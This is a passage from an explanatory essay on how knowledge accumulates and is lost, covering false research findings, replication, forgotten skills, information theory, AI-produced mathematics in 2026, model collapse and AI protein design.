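Whether such cycles could happen also depends on why φ is negative. If the cause is the burden of knowledge, obsolescence could help, because students can stop learning results that nobody needs. But if the cause is that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which Jones compares to catching the fish in a pond, obsolescence doesn't make those discoveries available again.

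## Findings that are false, forgotten or never connected

False findings, unlike obsolete ones, were never useful. Some true findings don't help either, because people have forgotten them or never connected them with the problem they could solve. None of these findings is part of the usable stock of knowledge, even if a library holds a copy.

### How a literature fills with errors

Suppose researchers honestly test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect a true effect 60 percent of the time. They call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. They find 60 of the 100 true effects, but 45 of the 900 false hypotheses, or 5 percent, also pass the test by chance. If journals publish only the significant results, 45 of the 105 published papers, or 43 percent, are wrong.

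*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives a general formula for this and adds a term for bias. Bias is the share of would-be negative results that researchers turn into positive ones, for example by leaving out certain patients or by trying several analyses and reporting the best. The table applies the formula to the same studies.

| Tested hypotheses that are true | Significant results that are true, no bias | With 10 percent bias |
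|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 82% |
| 10% | 57% | 33% |
| 1% | 11% | 4% |

The share of findings that are false depends most on the prior odds, meaning how likely the hypotheses were before anyone tested them. In Ioannidis's example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia when only about ten have one. The team finds six of the ten but also wrongly identifies about 5,000 others.

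On popular topics, several teams may test the same hypothesis. If ten teams test one that is false, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets a significant result. That team publishes, and the others may never report that they found nothing.

Whether most findings are false depends on values that Ioannidis had to assume. He estimated that about 85 percent of findings are true in good randomized trials with even prior odds, but at most about 20 percent in exploratory studies of disease risks. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect but called his proof partly circular, because under his model even good studies can supply only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that even without bias, fewer than half of findings would probably be true outside large randomized trials. The formula is sound, but it can't establish the title's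 claim, since nobody knows the prior odds across all of science.

In genetics, a pessimistic view of published findings was close to right. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Some of these links misdirected research for decades. In 1996, a study of 505 people tied a variant of the serotonin transporter gene to anxious personality traits. Psychiatrists went on to study this gene and a few others as causes of depression, usually in small samples. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied depression genes in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

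Geneticists had largely solved the problem by then. They now usually require a result that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests, so a search of 100,000 variants almost never gives a false alarm. Meeting that threshold takes very large samples, so each reliable finding requires more effort.

### Repeating the experiments

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) summarizes three large projects that repeated published experiments to check their results. The replications gave significant results for 39 percent of psychology experiments, 61 percent of 18 economics studies, and 62 percent of 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

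A larger project had similar results. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. They confirmed 55 percent of the claims, or 49 percent when counted by paper. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the repeats.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may have differed in some important way. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29 to 75 percent across 13 definitions. But low statistical power is a poor explanation for the failures, because most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time.

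If half of all findings are false at every date, the stock of true findings is half as large as it looks, but it doubles just as often. False findings slow this growth only if their share rises or if researchers waste a growing part of their effort on them.

The risk of error also grows when researchers combine findings. If each finding has a 55 percent chance of being sound, a project that relies on five unrelated findings has a 5 percent chance that all five are sound. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by testing each finding first, but testing also takes effort.

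Researchers don't seem to consistently avoid unreliable findings. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared 80 papers from three earlier replication projects and found that those that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12 percent of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

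Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. Using 228 papers that failed to replicate, they estimate that a published failure reduces a paper's citations by an average of 14 percent, and that the reduction grows over time. Their sample of failures is much larger, so some correction probably does happen, though a failed paper still keeps most of its citations.

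Researchers could also skip bad findings if they could recognize them in advance. In the earlier projects, experts who bet on the outcomes predicted them well. But in SCORE, the program that included the 2026 replications, expert and machine predictions were only modestly related to the results, according to the Center for Open Science.

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* gives a reason to worry less about the failure rate. Most papers attract few citations, so scientists can save effort by publishing first and replicating only the findings that others want to use. This is sensible, but someone has to do the replications and a journal has to publish them. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey of 100 leading journals in which 1 percent of published studies were replications.

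### Cheaper papers, scarce reviewers

Language models have made papers much easier to write. In 2025, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became common in biomedical abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. From these words, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. Many of these authors may only have wanted help with their English. Blake (2026) reports in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* that only about 0.1 percent of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use of AI.

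When machines make papers easy to write, people may test huge numbers of unlikely hypotheses, as in the bottom row of the table, though machine writing doesn't itself make a paper's findings less true. NHANES, a US health survey, records hundreds of facts about each participant, and software can compare them until something looks significant. In 2025, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues counted papers that used this survey to link a single factor with a single health condition. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 between January and early October 2024. They suspected that AI tools and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers, contributed to the increase. After they corrected for the number of tests, only about half of 28 reported links with depression remained significant.

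The extra papers need reviewers. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The association tripled its review committee to 28,000 people, so each member had fewer papers to handle, but recruiting that many people so quickly probably meant accepting less experienced ones.

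Journals can't always find more reviewers. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), a scientist describes how a journal rejected his paper unread because submissions had grown beyond what it could review. He had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months. Cutts (2026) reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that a website where researchers share papers before review has limited each author to two submissions a month. The limit reduces the number of papers but also blocks good papers by prolific authors.

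AI systems could do some of the reviewing, although Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that current tools are unreliable. How much AI can help depends on the field. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof completely, so mathematicians can accept many more proofs without accepting more errors. But checking a claimed link between diet and depression requires new data.

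### Copying errors and the size of a population

People can also lose knowledge that is true and useful. People who learn a craft by watching an expert usually end up slightly worse than the expert. Occasionally a learner gets lucky and ends up better, and the next generation can copy that person instead. A large population has more learners, so more of them get lucky.

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expresses this as an equation. In simplified notation,

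change in average skill per generation = −loss + spread × (0.577 + ln N)

Loss is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, spread is how much learners differ, and N is the number of people learning the skill. Suppose the spread is 1 and a difficult skill, such as making a fishing net, has a loss of 8. Average skill then rises by 0.87 per generation with 4,000 learners but falls by 0.74 with 800. A simpler skill with a loss of 6 improves in both populations.

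As a difficult craft deteriorates, people turn to simpler versions that are easier to copy, and the decline stops when gains and losses balance. The equation therefore gives the maximum difficulty a skill can have before people start to lose it. With a spread of 1, a group of 800 learners can make up for a loss of at most 7.3, and a group of 8,000 for at most 9.6, so ten times as many people can sustain only somewhat harder skills.

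Henrich used the model to explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, one of the regions in Kremer's comparison that rising seas cut off at the end of the last ice age. He estimated that about 800 Tasmanians would have been learning a given skill at any time. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds. The Tasmanians had no fishhooks, nets, boomerangs or spear-throwers. Their ancestors had made bone tools for at least 15,000 years, but the tools became rarer and cruder and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record around the same time.

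Archaeologists have objected that the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich acknowledges this and says his argument doesn't depend on fishing. Another objection is that his list mixes tools that people lost with tools they may never have had. Some archaeologists also think the Tasmanians gave up certain tools because they had better options, such as grease instead of fitted clothing. Henrich answers that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place, used bows, nets, sewn clothing and bark canoes. They were also more numerous and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

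The most serious objection is that Tasmanian technology may not have declined overall. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the archaeology which found that people lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich's model predicts the opposite, that people should lose complex skills first.

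Comparisons between societies are mixed too. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger ones had more varied and complex tools. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a summary in which more than two thirds of tests didn't support a link with population size. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted complex tools better than population size did. So copying errors can cause a small population to lose skills, but Tasmania is a doubtful example.

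### Inventions that disappear together

In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) simulate a population that gains and loses tools. Some inventions are lucky leaps that don't depend on existing tools. Each leap makes other inventions possible. Once people have a fishing net, for instance, they can invent weights to sink it and a similar net for catching land animals. They can also combine a new tool with older ones. If they forget the original invention, everything associated with it disappears too.

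The number of tools eventually levels off, when people forget tools as fast as they invent them. A population twice as large makes twice as many lucky leaps per generation and forgets each tool half as often, because twice as many people know it. It can therefore sustain four times as many inventions from lucky leaps. If people can also combine these inventions in pairs, the population can sustain 16 times as many combinations.

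Specialization also leaves fewer people to preserve each piece of knowledge. A group of 100 in which ten people know every tool and the rest know only half of them has about as many tools as a group of fewer than 75 in which everyone knows every tool.

The middle reading of the premise can be true in this model without leading to endless growth. Each lucky leap produces more combinations when there are more tools to combine it with. But people with more tools also have more to forget, and under a wide range of settings the losses grow until they equal the gains.

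Some inventions raise the limit. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) adds to its model inventions such as writing, which makes people less likely to forget other inventions, and better farming, which supports a larger population. In the model, halving the rate of forgetting doubles the number of lucky leaps a population can sustain and quadruples the number of combinations. Societies with printing and cheap digital copies should therefore have a very high limit for anything people can write down.

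### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some skills are hard to write down, and the number of people who have them can be tiny. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design depends on such skills. Designers they interviewed described relying on judgment that new colleagues took years to acquire by working with experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a limited sense, because if design work stopped and the designers retired, a later generation would have to reinvent part of that work even with the documents in hand.

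They also compared how long early bomb programs took. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, opened in 1943 and tested a bomb a little over two years later. Soviet scientists had detailed descriptions of that bomb from spies but needed four years after starting their full-scale program in 1945. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years after deciding in 1947 to build a bomb. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because both countries also had to build the plants that made their plutonium.

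A later American case is clearer. In the 2000s, engineers renovating old warheads needed a secret material called Fogbank, which the United States had last made in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and almost everyone who knew it had left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the material didn't work properly. They eventually discovered that Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning methods removed it. The first makers hadn't known this, so they could not have written it down. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

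### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood to the fingers and toes. He got the idea by reading two sets of medical papers that had almost nothing to do with each other. One set reported that Raynaud's patients often have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that narrow too easily. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less sticky and blood vessels less likely to narrow. Swanson called connections like this "undiscovered public knowledge" because anyone could have read both sets but nobody had put them together.

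In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. Among those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold no longer triggered an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease didn't benefit. The trial was small, so it offers modest support for Swanson's idea. In 1988, Swanson also linked magnesium deficiency with migraine through 11 neglected connections. Later trials of magnesium gave mixed results.

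Swanson and Neil Smalheiser then wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the terms two sets of papers have in common. Later programs search far more widely. In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained one on 3.3 million abstracts, mostly about materials, to learn which words appear in similar contexts. They used it to rank materials that might turn heat into electricity but that nobody had studied for this purpose. To test the program, they gave it only abstracts published before a certain year. Over the next five years, scientists studied its top 50 choices about eight times as often as randomly chosen materials.

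That is good evidence that old papers contain clues about useful materials, but weaker evidence of neglected connections, because scientists soon studied those materials without the program's help. A connection is more clearly neglected if a problem has been solved but experts believe it hasn't. In October 2025, mathematicians using OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that a specialist website still listed as open.

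A mathematician can check an old proof soon after finding it, but doctors have to test a possible treatment in a trial. Automated searches for treatments can suggest far more connections than doctors can test, so they run into the limit that Weitzman described. Better searches help most when they rank the candidates well or when tests are cheap.

### Growth against loss and noise

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, combines growth and several kinds of loss in one equation. He calls growth autocatalytic when existing knowledge speeds up the production of more. If v is the amount of knowledge people produce per year,

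dv/dt = a × v² × (1 − b × v) − c × v

Here a is the strength of this feedback, and b represents limits on energy, money and the environment. The last term, c, covers obsolescence, false information, the effort of filtering it out, and resistance to new ideas.

The first term assumes more than the strong reading of the premise does. Without b and c, each fixed addition to the stock of knowledge multiplies the speed of discovery by the same factor. This is one of the cases in which Kurzweil found that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Dolgonosov justifies the term by arguing that each discovery connects with all earlier ones, but he doesn't measure whether those connections are useful.

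The other two terms prevent the explosion. If b × c / a is more than 1/4, knowledge production falls to zero from any starting point. If the ratio is less than 1/4, production settles at a constant rate, unless it starts too low and falls to zero. So even an equation based on a very strong form of the premise can lead to linear growth.

The loss term is also unusual because it slows production without removing anything from the stock. Total knowledge can stop growing but never fall, so the model can't represent people forgetting how to make bone tools or Fogbank.

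Dolgonosov compares the model with the number of international patent applications per year, which rose until about 2020 and then leveled off at around 300,000. The curve fits well from 1998 onward. He leaves out the first two decades of data because, he argues, a new filing system takes time to reflect the world's output. His curve starts at 15,000 applications a year in 1900, long before the system opened in 1978. With his settings, a starting value below about 12,500 would have led to collapse.

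The fit provides little evidence about loss and noise. Dolgonosov sets c at 1 percent a year rather than measuring it, assuming that a technology lasts about a century. Setting it to zero would raise the final plateau by only about 4 percent. The data also can't separate false information from obsolescence, because both are part of c. The fitted equation leaves out research effort too, so growth would look like an effect of accumulated knowledge even if the real cause was that more people and companies were filing patents.

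He expects AI to strengthen the feedback and make the number of applications rise again, while also adding to the noise. The patent data can't test this yet. Even when they can, the model would be hard to prove wrong, because he allows a, b and c to change as technology changes. He could explain a rise in applications by a higher a, or a fall by a higher c.

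## Whether processing old information can yield new knowledge

Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome without examining any patients, because everything he needed was already published. If computers can make such discoveries on a large scale, research could speed up even without new data. But a theorem of information theory seems to imply that old data can't yield anything new.

### What processing can't add

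Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, and a doctor relies on a test that is right 90 percent of the time. Copying the result onto three forms doesn't make the doctor more likely to be right, and neither does asking an AI system for a ten-page analysis of it. Running two more independent, equally accurate tests does, because the majority of three is right 97 percent of the time.

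The general rule is the data processing inequality. Write X for the thing the data describe, Y for the data, and Z for whatever someone computes from the data without looking at X again. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. In the example, the patient's condition is one bit of uncertainty, and the test result removes 0.53 bits. Processing the result can preserve those 0.53 bits or lose some of them. If a clerk miscopies one result in ten, a doctor who reads the copy is right only 82 percent of the time, and 0.32 bits remain.

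The inequality applies to all the data taken together, so it is consistent with discoveries like Swanson's. If one archive holds the first digit of a two-digit code and another holds the second, someone who reads both learns the full code, which neither archive contains, but still can't learn a third digit. The papers Swanson read gave him good reason to expect that fish oil would help, but they didn't record what happens when Raynaud's patients take it, so doctors had to run a trial.

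### Three years of Sundays

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 as prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't, but didn't find its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found in 1903 that they are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that the search had taken him "three years of Sundays".

Cole and everyone who heard his answer clearly learned something, even though the rules of arithmetic had fixed those factors all along. The data processing inequality comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information. In that theory, a message carries information only if it could have been different. A mathematical fact couldn't have been, so Cole's answer contains zero bits.

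The other standard measure gives much the same result. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can start from a set of axioms and print every theorem that follows, so the complete list is barely more complex than the axioms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are both easy to write down, so by either measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it ended up with a large network that encodes a lot of strategy.

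Both measures leave out the amount of computation required. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the factors of 2^67 − 1 as soon as it saw the number. Cole needed three years to find them, but anyone can check them in a few minutes by multiplying.

### Information for a reasoner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this cost into account. They start with some data, X, and a limit on computing time. Among all the programs that run within the limit, they look for the one that minimizes

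length of the program + expected value of log₂(1 / P(X))

P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the observed data, so the second term is the number of bits needed to specify what the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the amount of structure that a reasoner with this much time can learn from them. The second term, called time-bounded entropy, measures the part that looks random to that reasoner.

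Here is how the measure treats four sequences of a million binary digits.

| Sequence | Structure to learn (epiplexity) | Part that looks random |
|---|---|---|
| 010101… | Almost none | Almost none |
| Coin tosses | Almost none | About a million bits |
| Output of a secure random number generator with a 256-digit key | Almost none | About a million bits |
| English text in binary code | A lot | A lot |

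The third row shows how much the reasoner matters. The generator is an ordinary program, so anyone with the key can reproduce the whole sequence, which contains only 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure. Without the key, a reasoner with realistic computing time can't distinguish the sequence from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove this on the assumption that secure generators exist. Nobody has proved that assumption, but modern cryptography relies on it.

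In that row, computation creates only apparent randomness, but it can also create structure worth learning. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. Someone with unlimited time could predict any pattern by running the rules, but someone with less time does better to learn about the objects that appear, such as "gliders", small shapes that move across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, so an observer can learn more from the data than anyone put into the program that generated the data.

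Researchers can estimate epiplexity by watching a neural network learn. Suppose a network's prediction error starts at 5 bits per word, falls in a straight line to 3 bits over the first million words, and then stays there. The area between this curve and the final level is a million bits, which is roughly how much structure the network has learned.

Data can have high epiplexity without being true or useful. A large library of horoscopes, for example, has patterns to learn. Finzi and colleagues warn that their measure doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on any particular new task. They also leave open how much structure computation can create. They prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as data sets get bigger, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth, in which each doubling of the data adds about the same amount.

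The data processing inequality still limits what anyone could ever conclude about the world from a set of data, and epiplexity concerns how much of that a reasoner can work out in the time available. With more time, the best description of the same data gets shorter or stays the same, because the reasoner can use programs that were too slow before. In the growth equation, this extra computation is research effort, R, which can raise the flow of discoveries while the stock of knowledge, A, stays the same.

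### The mathematics of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model that solved or made progress on 372 open mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. For 42 percent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) notes.

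On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. In early December, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than people resolved from 1992 to 2025, when they resolved at most four in any one year.

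The models worked from mathematics that people had already published and made no observations of nature. Existing knowledge therefore already implied the answers, much as arithmetic implied the factors of 2^67 − 1. Reaching them took more skilled reasoning than anyone had yet applied.

For some earlier Erdős problems, mathematicians only had to search the literature with GPT-5 to find published solutions. The October results needed new proofs, often built from known methods.

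The best example concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on the center line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians could rule them out only from a sliver at each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model ruled them out of an eighth of the strip on each side. Its 199-page paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

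The mathematician Roman Sauer had a similar experience with two other problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, he writes that a favorite trick of his and two papers based on it turned up in both solutions, though he thought the problems "could not be farther apart".

These are combinations of existing ideas. Most of the October results are general proofs, which no search through individual cases could supply. Only 21 percent are counterexamples, which would be less impressive if the models had found them by trying huge numbers of cases, as a program sometimes can. djbinder found about the same share of counterexamples among AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter among human solutions over the past decade.

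The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much, the whole run of 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That total excludes the cost of building the model and the cost of the zeta-function result, which probably took far more computing than the other results.

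### What the mathematics says about the premise

This evidence strongly supports the weak reading, that people (and now machines) make new knowledge out of old, but its support for the other two readings is much weaker. The stock of published mathematics was only slightly larger in 2026 than in 2025, yet solutions to the top 100 problems came at least 16 times as fast as in the best earlier year. Such a small increase can't explain that jump at any plausible value of φ. The cause was a new and much better kind of research effort. People did have to learn how to build the AI models, and whether AI can speed up that kind of learning is a separate question.

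Two things that happened in October bear on φ, and they point in opposite directions. The first is knowledge feedback within a single batch of papers, where several of the new results led directly to others. One paper settles whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions, and its proof relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta-function result.

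However, the model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried. If OpenAI ran the same model on the remaining 3,600, it would probably solve a smaller share, because it has already solved most of the ones it can, much as the easiest fish are caught first in Jones's pond. A better model could solve more, but that would be an improvement in research effort, and the value of φ would be as uncertain as before.

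People also have to understand a result before they can build on it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who absorbed the ideas in all 372 cases would find new uses for them. Some mathematicians doubt that they can do this without access to the model. If they are right, the proofs have accumulated faster than they have become usable knowledge, unless AI systems build on them too.

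### Old observations and missing ones

Mathematics is unusual because nothing outside it can change whether a theorem follows from its axioms. Empirical sciences depend on facts that even a perfect reasoner would have to learn from observation, such as the mass of the electron or whether a drug causes liver damage.

People can discover new laws in old observations. Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets, and after he died in 1601, Johannes Kepler spent years calculating with the records. Kepler found a circular orbit for Mars that fitted most of the data but missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He rejected it because he knew that Brahe's measurements were more accurate than that, and he later concluded that Mars moves in an ellipse. Older astronomers' measurements were often off by 10 minutes or so,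 and no amount of calculation with those would have given him a reason to reject the circle.

An AI system with today's scientific records is in Kepler's position. It may well find laws and treatments that people have missed, and the mathematics of 2026 makes that more likely, because it shows how much good reasoning people had left undone. But the figure of 32 problems out of 100 can't be applied to medicine or physics, because nobody knows what share of the open questions in those fields could be answered from existing records. Any proposed answers would also still need testing.

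### Refitting a bell curve

AI developers also use old information by training new models on text that earlier models generated, which can cause errors to build up. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models are trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A bell curve is enough to illustrate the process.

Take 100 people's heights and fit a bell curve to them, using their average and their variance (the average squared distance from the average height). Throw the heights away, draw 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, and fit a new curve to those. Then repeat. Each fit measures the spread of a sample around that sample's own average, which always lies in the middle of it, so the variance comes out slightly too small. With 100 heights, the expected loss is 1 percent per generation:

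expected variance after n generations = 0.99ⁿ × original variance

After 100 generations, the average variance is about 37 percent of the original. Most runs end up with less than that, because a few with unusually large variance raise the average.

| Generation | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variance, old data thrown away | 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| Variance in a typical run, old data thrown away | 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 0.004% |
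| Expected variance, all data kept | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays at 100 percent, but the variance in a typical run still drops to about 36 percent after 100 generations, because random errors compound and no real heights remain to correct them. The data processing inequality would lead one to expect this, since the first 100 heights contained all the information about real people and every later generation is a processed copy.

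When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. If one document in 1,000 is in a particular dialect, a random sample of 100 documents has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample without the dialect can't write in it, so later models trained only on that model's output can't learn it either.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a real language model, though a small one by the standards of the time. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. The jackrabbit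 example became famous, and many people concluded that AI would get worse as the web filled with AI-generated text.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out the same year that developers don't normally throw their old data away. They let the artificial data pile up alongside the original and found that the collapse disappeared in language models trained on short stories, in a model of molecules and in a model of faces. The last row of the table does the same for heights. In generation k, the 100 newest heights are only one part in k of the pool, and the expected loss works out at 1/k² percent. The losses therefore add up to

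1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = 1.64 percent

however long the process goes on. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, a basic method of fitting a line to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, it never exceeds 1.64 times.

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later found that if even 1 percent of the training data is artificial and of lower quality, adding more data in the same proportions may eventually stop helping. An average of thermometer readings behaves the same way. If one thermometer in 100 reads 2 degrees too high, the average will be 0.02 degrees too high, whether it includes a thousand readings or a billion. This finding is compatible with the earlier result, since the error stays small but never goes away. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that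 much of the dispute comes from inconsistent definitions of model collapse, of which they counted eight in the research literature. They also judged that the most alarming predictions rest on conditions that don't match how developers train models.

Keeping the original data prevents most of the damage, but the next model will be better than the last only if something sorts good output from bad.

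### Why self-play and proof checkers work

AlphaZero improved by training entirely on its own games. For each position, its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure then plays out many continuations, which usually leads to a better move than the network's first suggestion. When the game ends, the rules determine who won. The network learns to predict both the moves that the search chose and the actual result, which improves the next round of searching. After about nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs.

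The bell curve procedure had nothing like the rules of chess to correct its errors. It never compared the hundredth set of heights with real people, so errors passed from one generation to the next. In chess, checkmate means the same thing in every game, so a network that overrates a position will lose games from it and learn to stop. The rules add no information in Shannon's sense, since they were there from the start, but they let the program use computing time to learn their consequences without drifting away from the rules.

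Proof checkers do the same job for mathematics. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 50 are correct. A successor trained on all 1,000 trains mostly on incorrect proofs. If Lean is used to filter out the 950 incorrect ones, the successor learns from 50 correct proofs. Some of these may be of theorems that its predecessor could prove only once in 20 attempts. The successor will probably prove those theorems more reliably and can then try harder ones. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking Cole's factors was much easier than finding them.

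Even a fallible checker can help. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues trained models on artificial data for two tasks, one in algebra and one in summarizing news, and selecting the better outputs prevented collapse in both. But Bingji Yi and colleagues found in 2025 that unless the checker is perfectly reliable, the early gains level off and may reverse, because the model gradually takes on the checker's errors.

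A perfect checker doesn't guarantee variety either, because it can only check what it is given. KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly from self-play, is far stronger than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit its weaknesses. This opponent beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games, though ordinary amateurs could beat the opponent. It won partly by building a kind of circular position that KataGo misjudged. The rules of Go had scored all of KataGo's games against itself correctly, but such positions presumably seldom came up in them.

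### 322 proteins

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. The laws of physics determine whether one protein sticks to another, but nobody can calculate the answer reliably enough to skip the experiment. OpenAI encountered this limit in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026.

Researchers asked the GPT-6.2 model to design very small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on a larger one, a common first step toward a drug. They gave it the structures of five target proteins and marked where the new ones should attach. The model wrote code that produced three-dimensional shapes. A specialized program then supplied amino-acid sequences to fit the shapes, and others picked out the most promising candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 (10.9 percent)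 showed evidence of binding.

The models did much better than blind guessing would have because they were trained on decades of measurements of real proteins. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that only about one random protein in 100 billion binds to ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy. Their target was different, so the comparison is loose, but blind guessing would surely have needed far more than 322 attempts.

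Yet computer programs had rated all 322 candidates as promising, and 287 showed no binding in laboratory tests. If the programs rated them all equally promising, each test supplied about half a bit of information that the predictions lacked, or about 160 bits in total. Further processing of the same predictions could not have replaced those tests, although a better model might have made better predictions from the same data.

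The tests also showed that success varied widely between targets, which the screening had not revealed. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, the immune protein IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for existing small binding proteins. For one target, 75 of 88 sequences bound, and for another, only 8 of 59 did.

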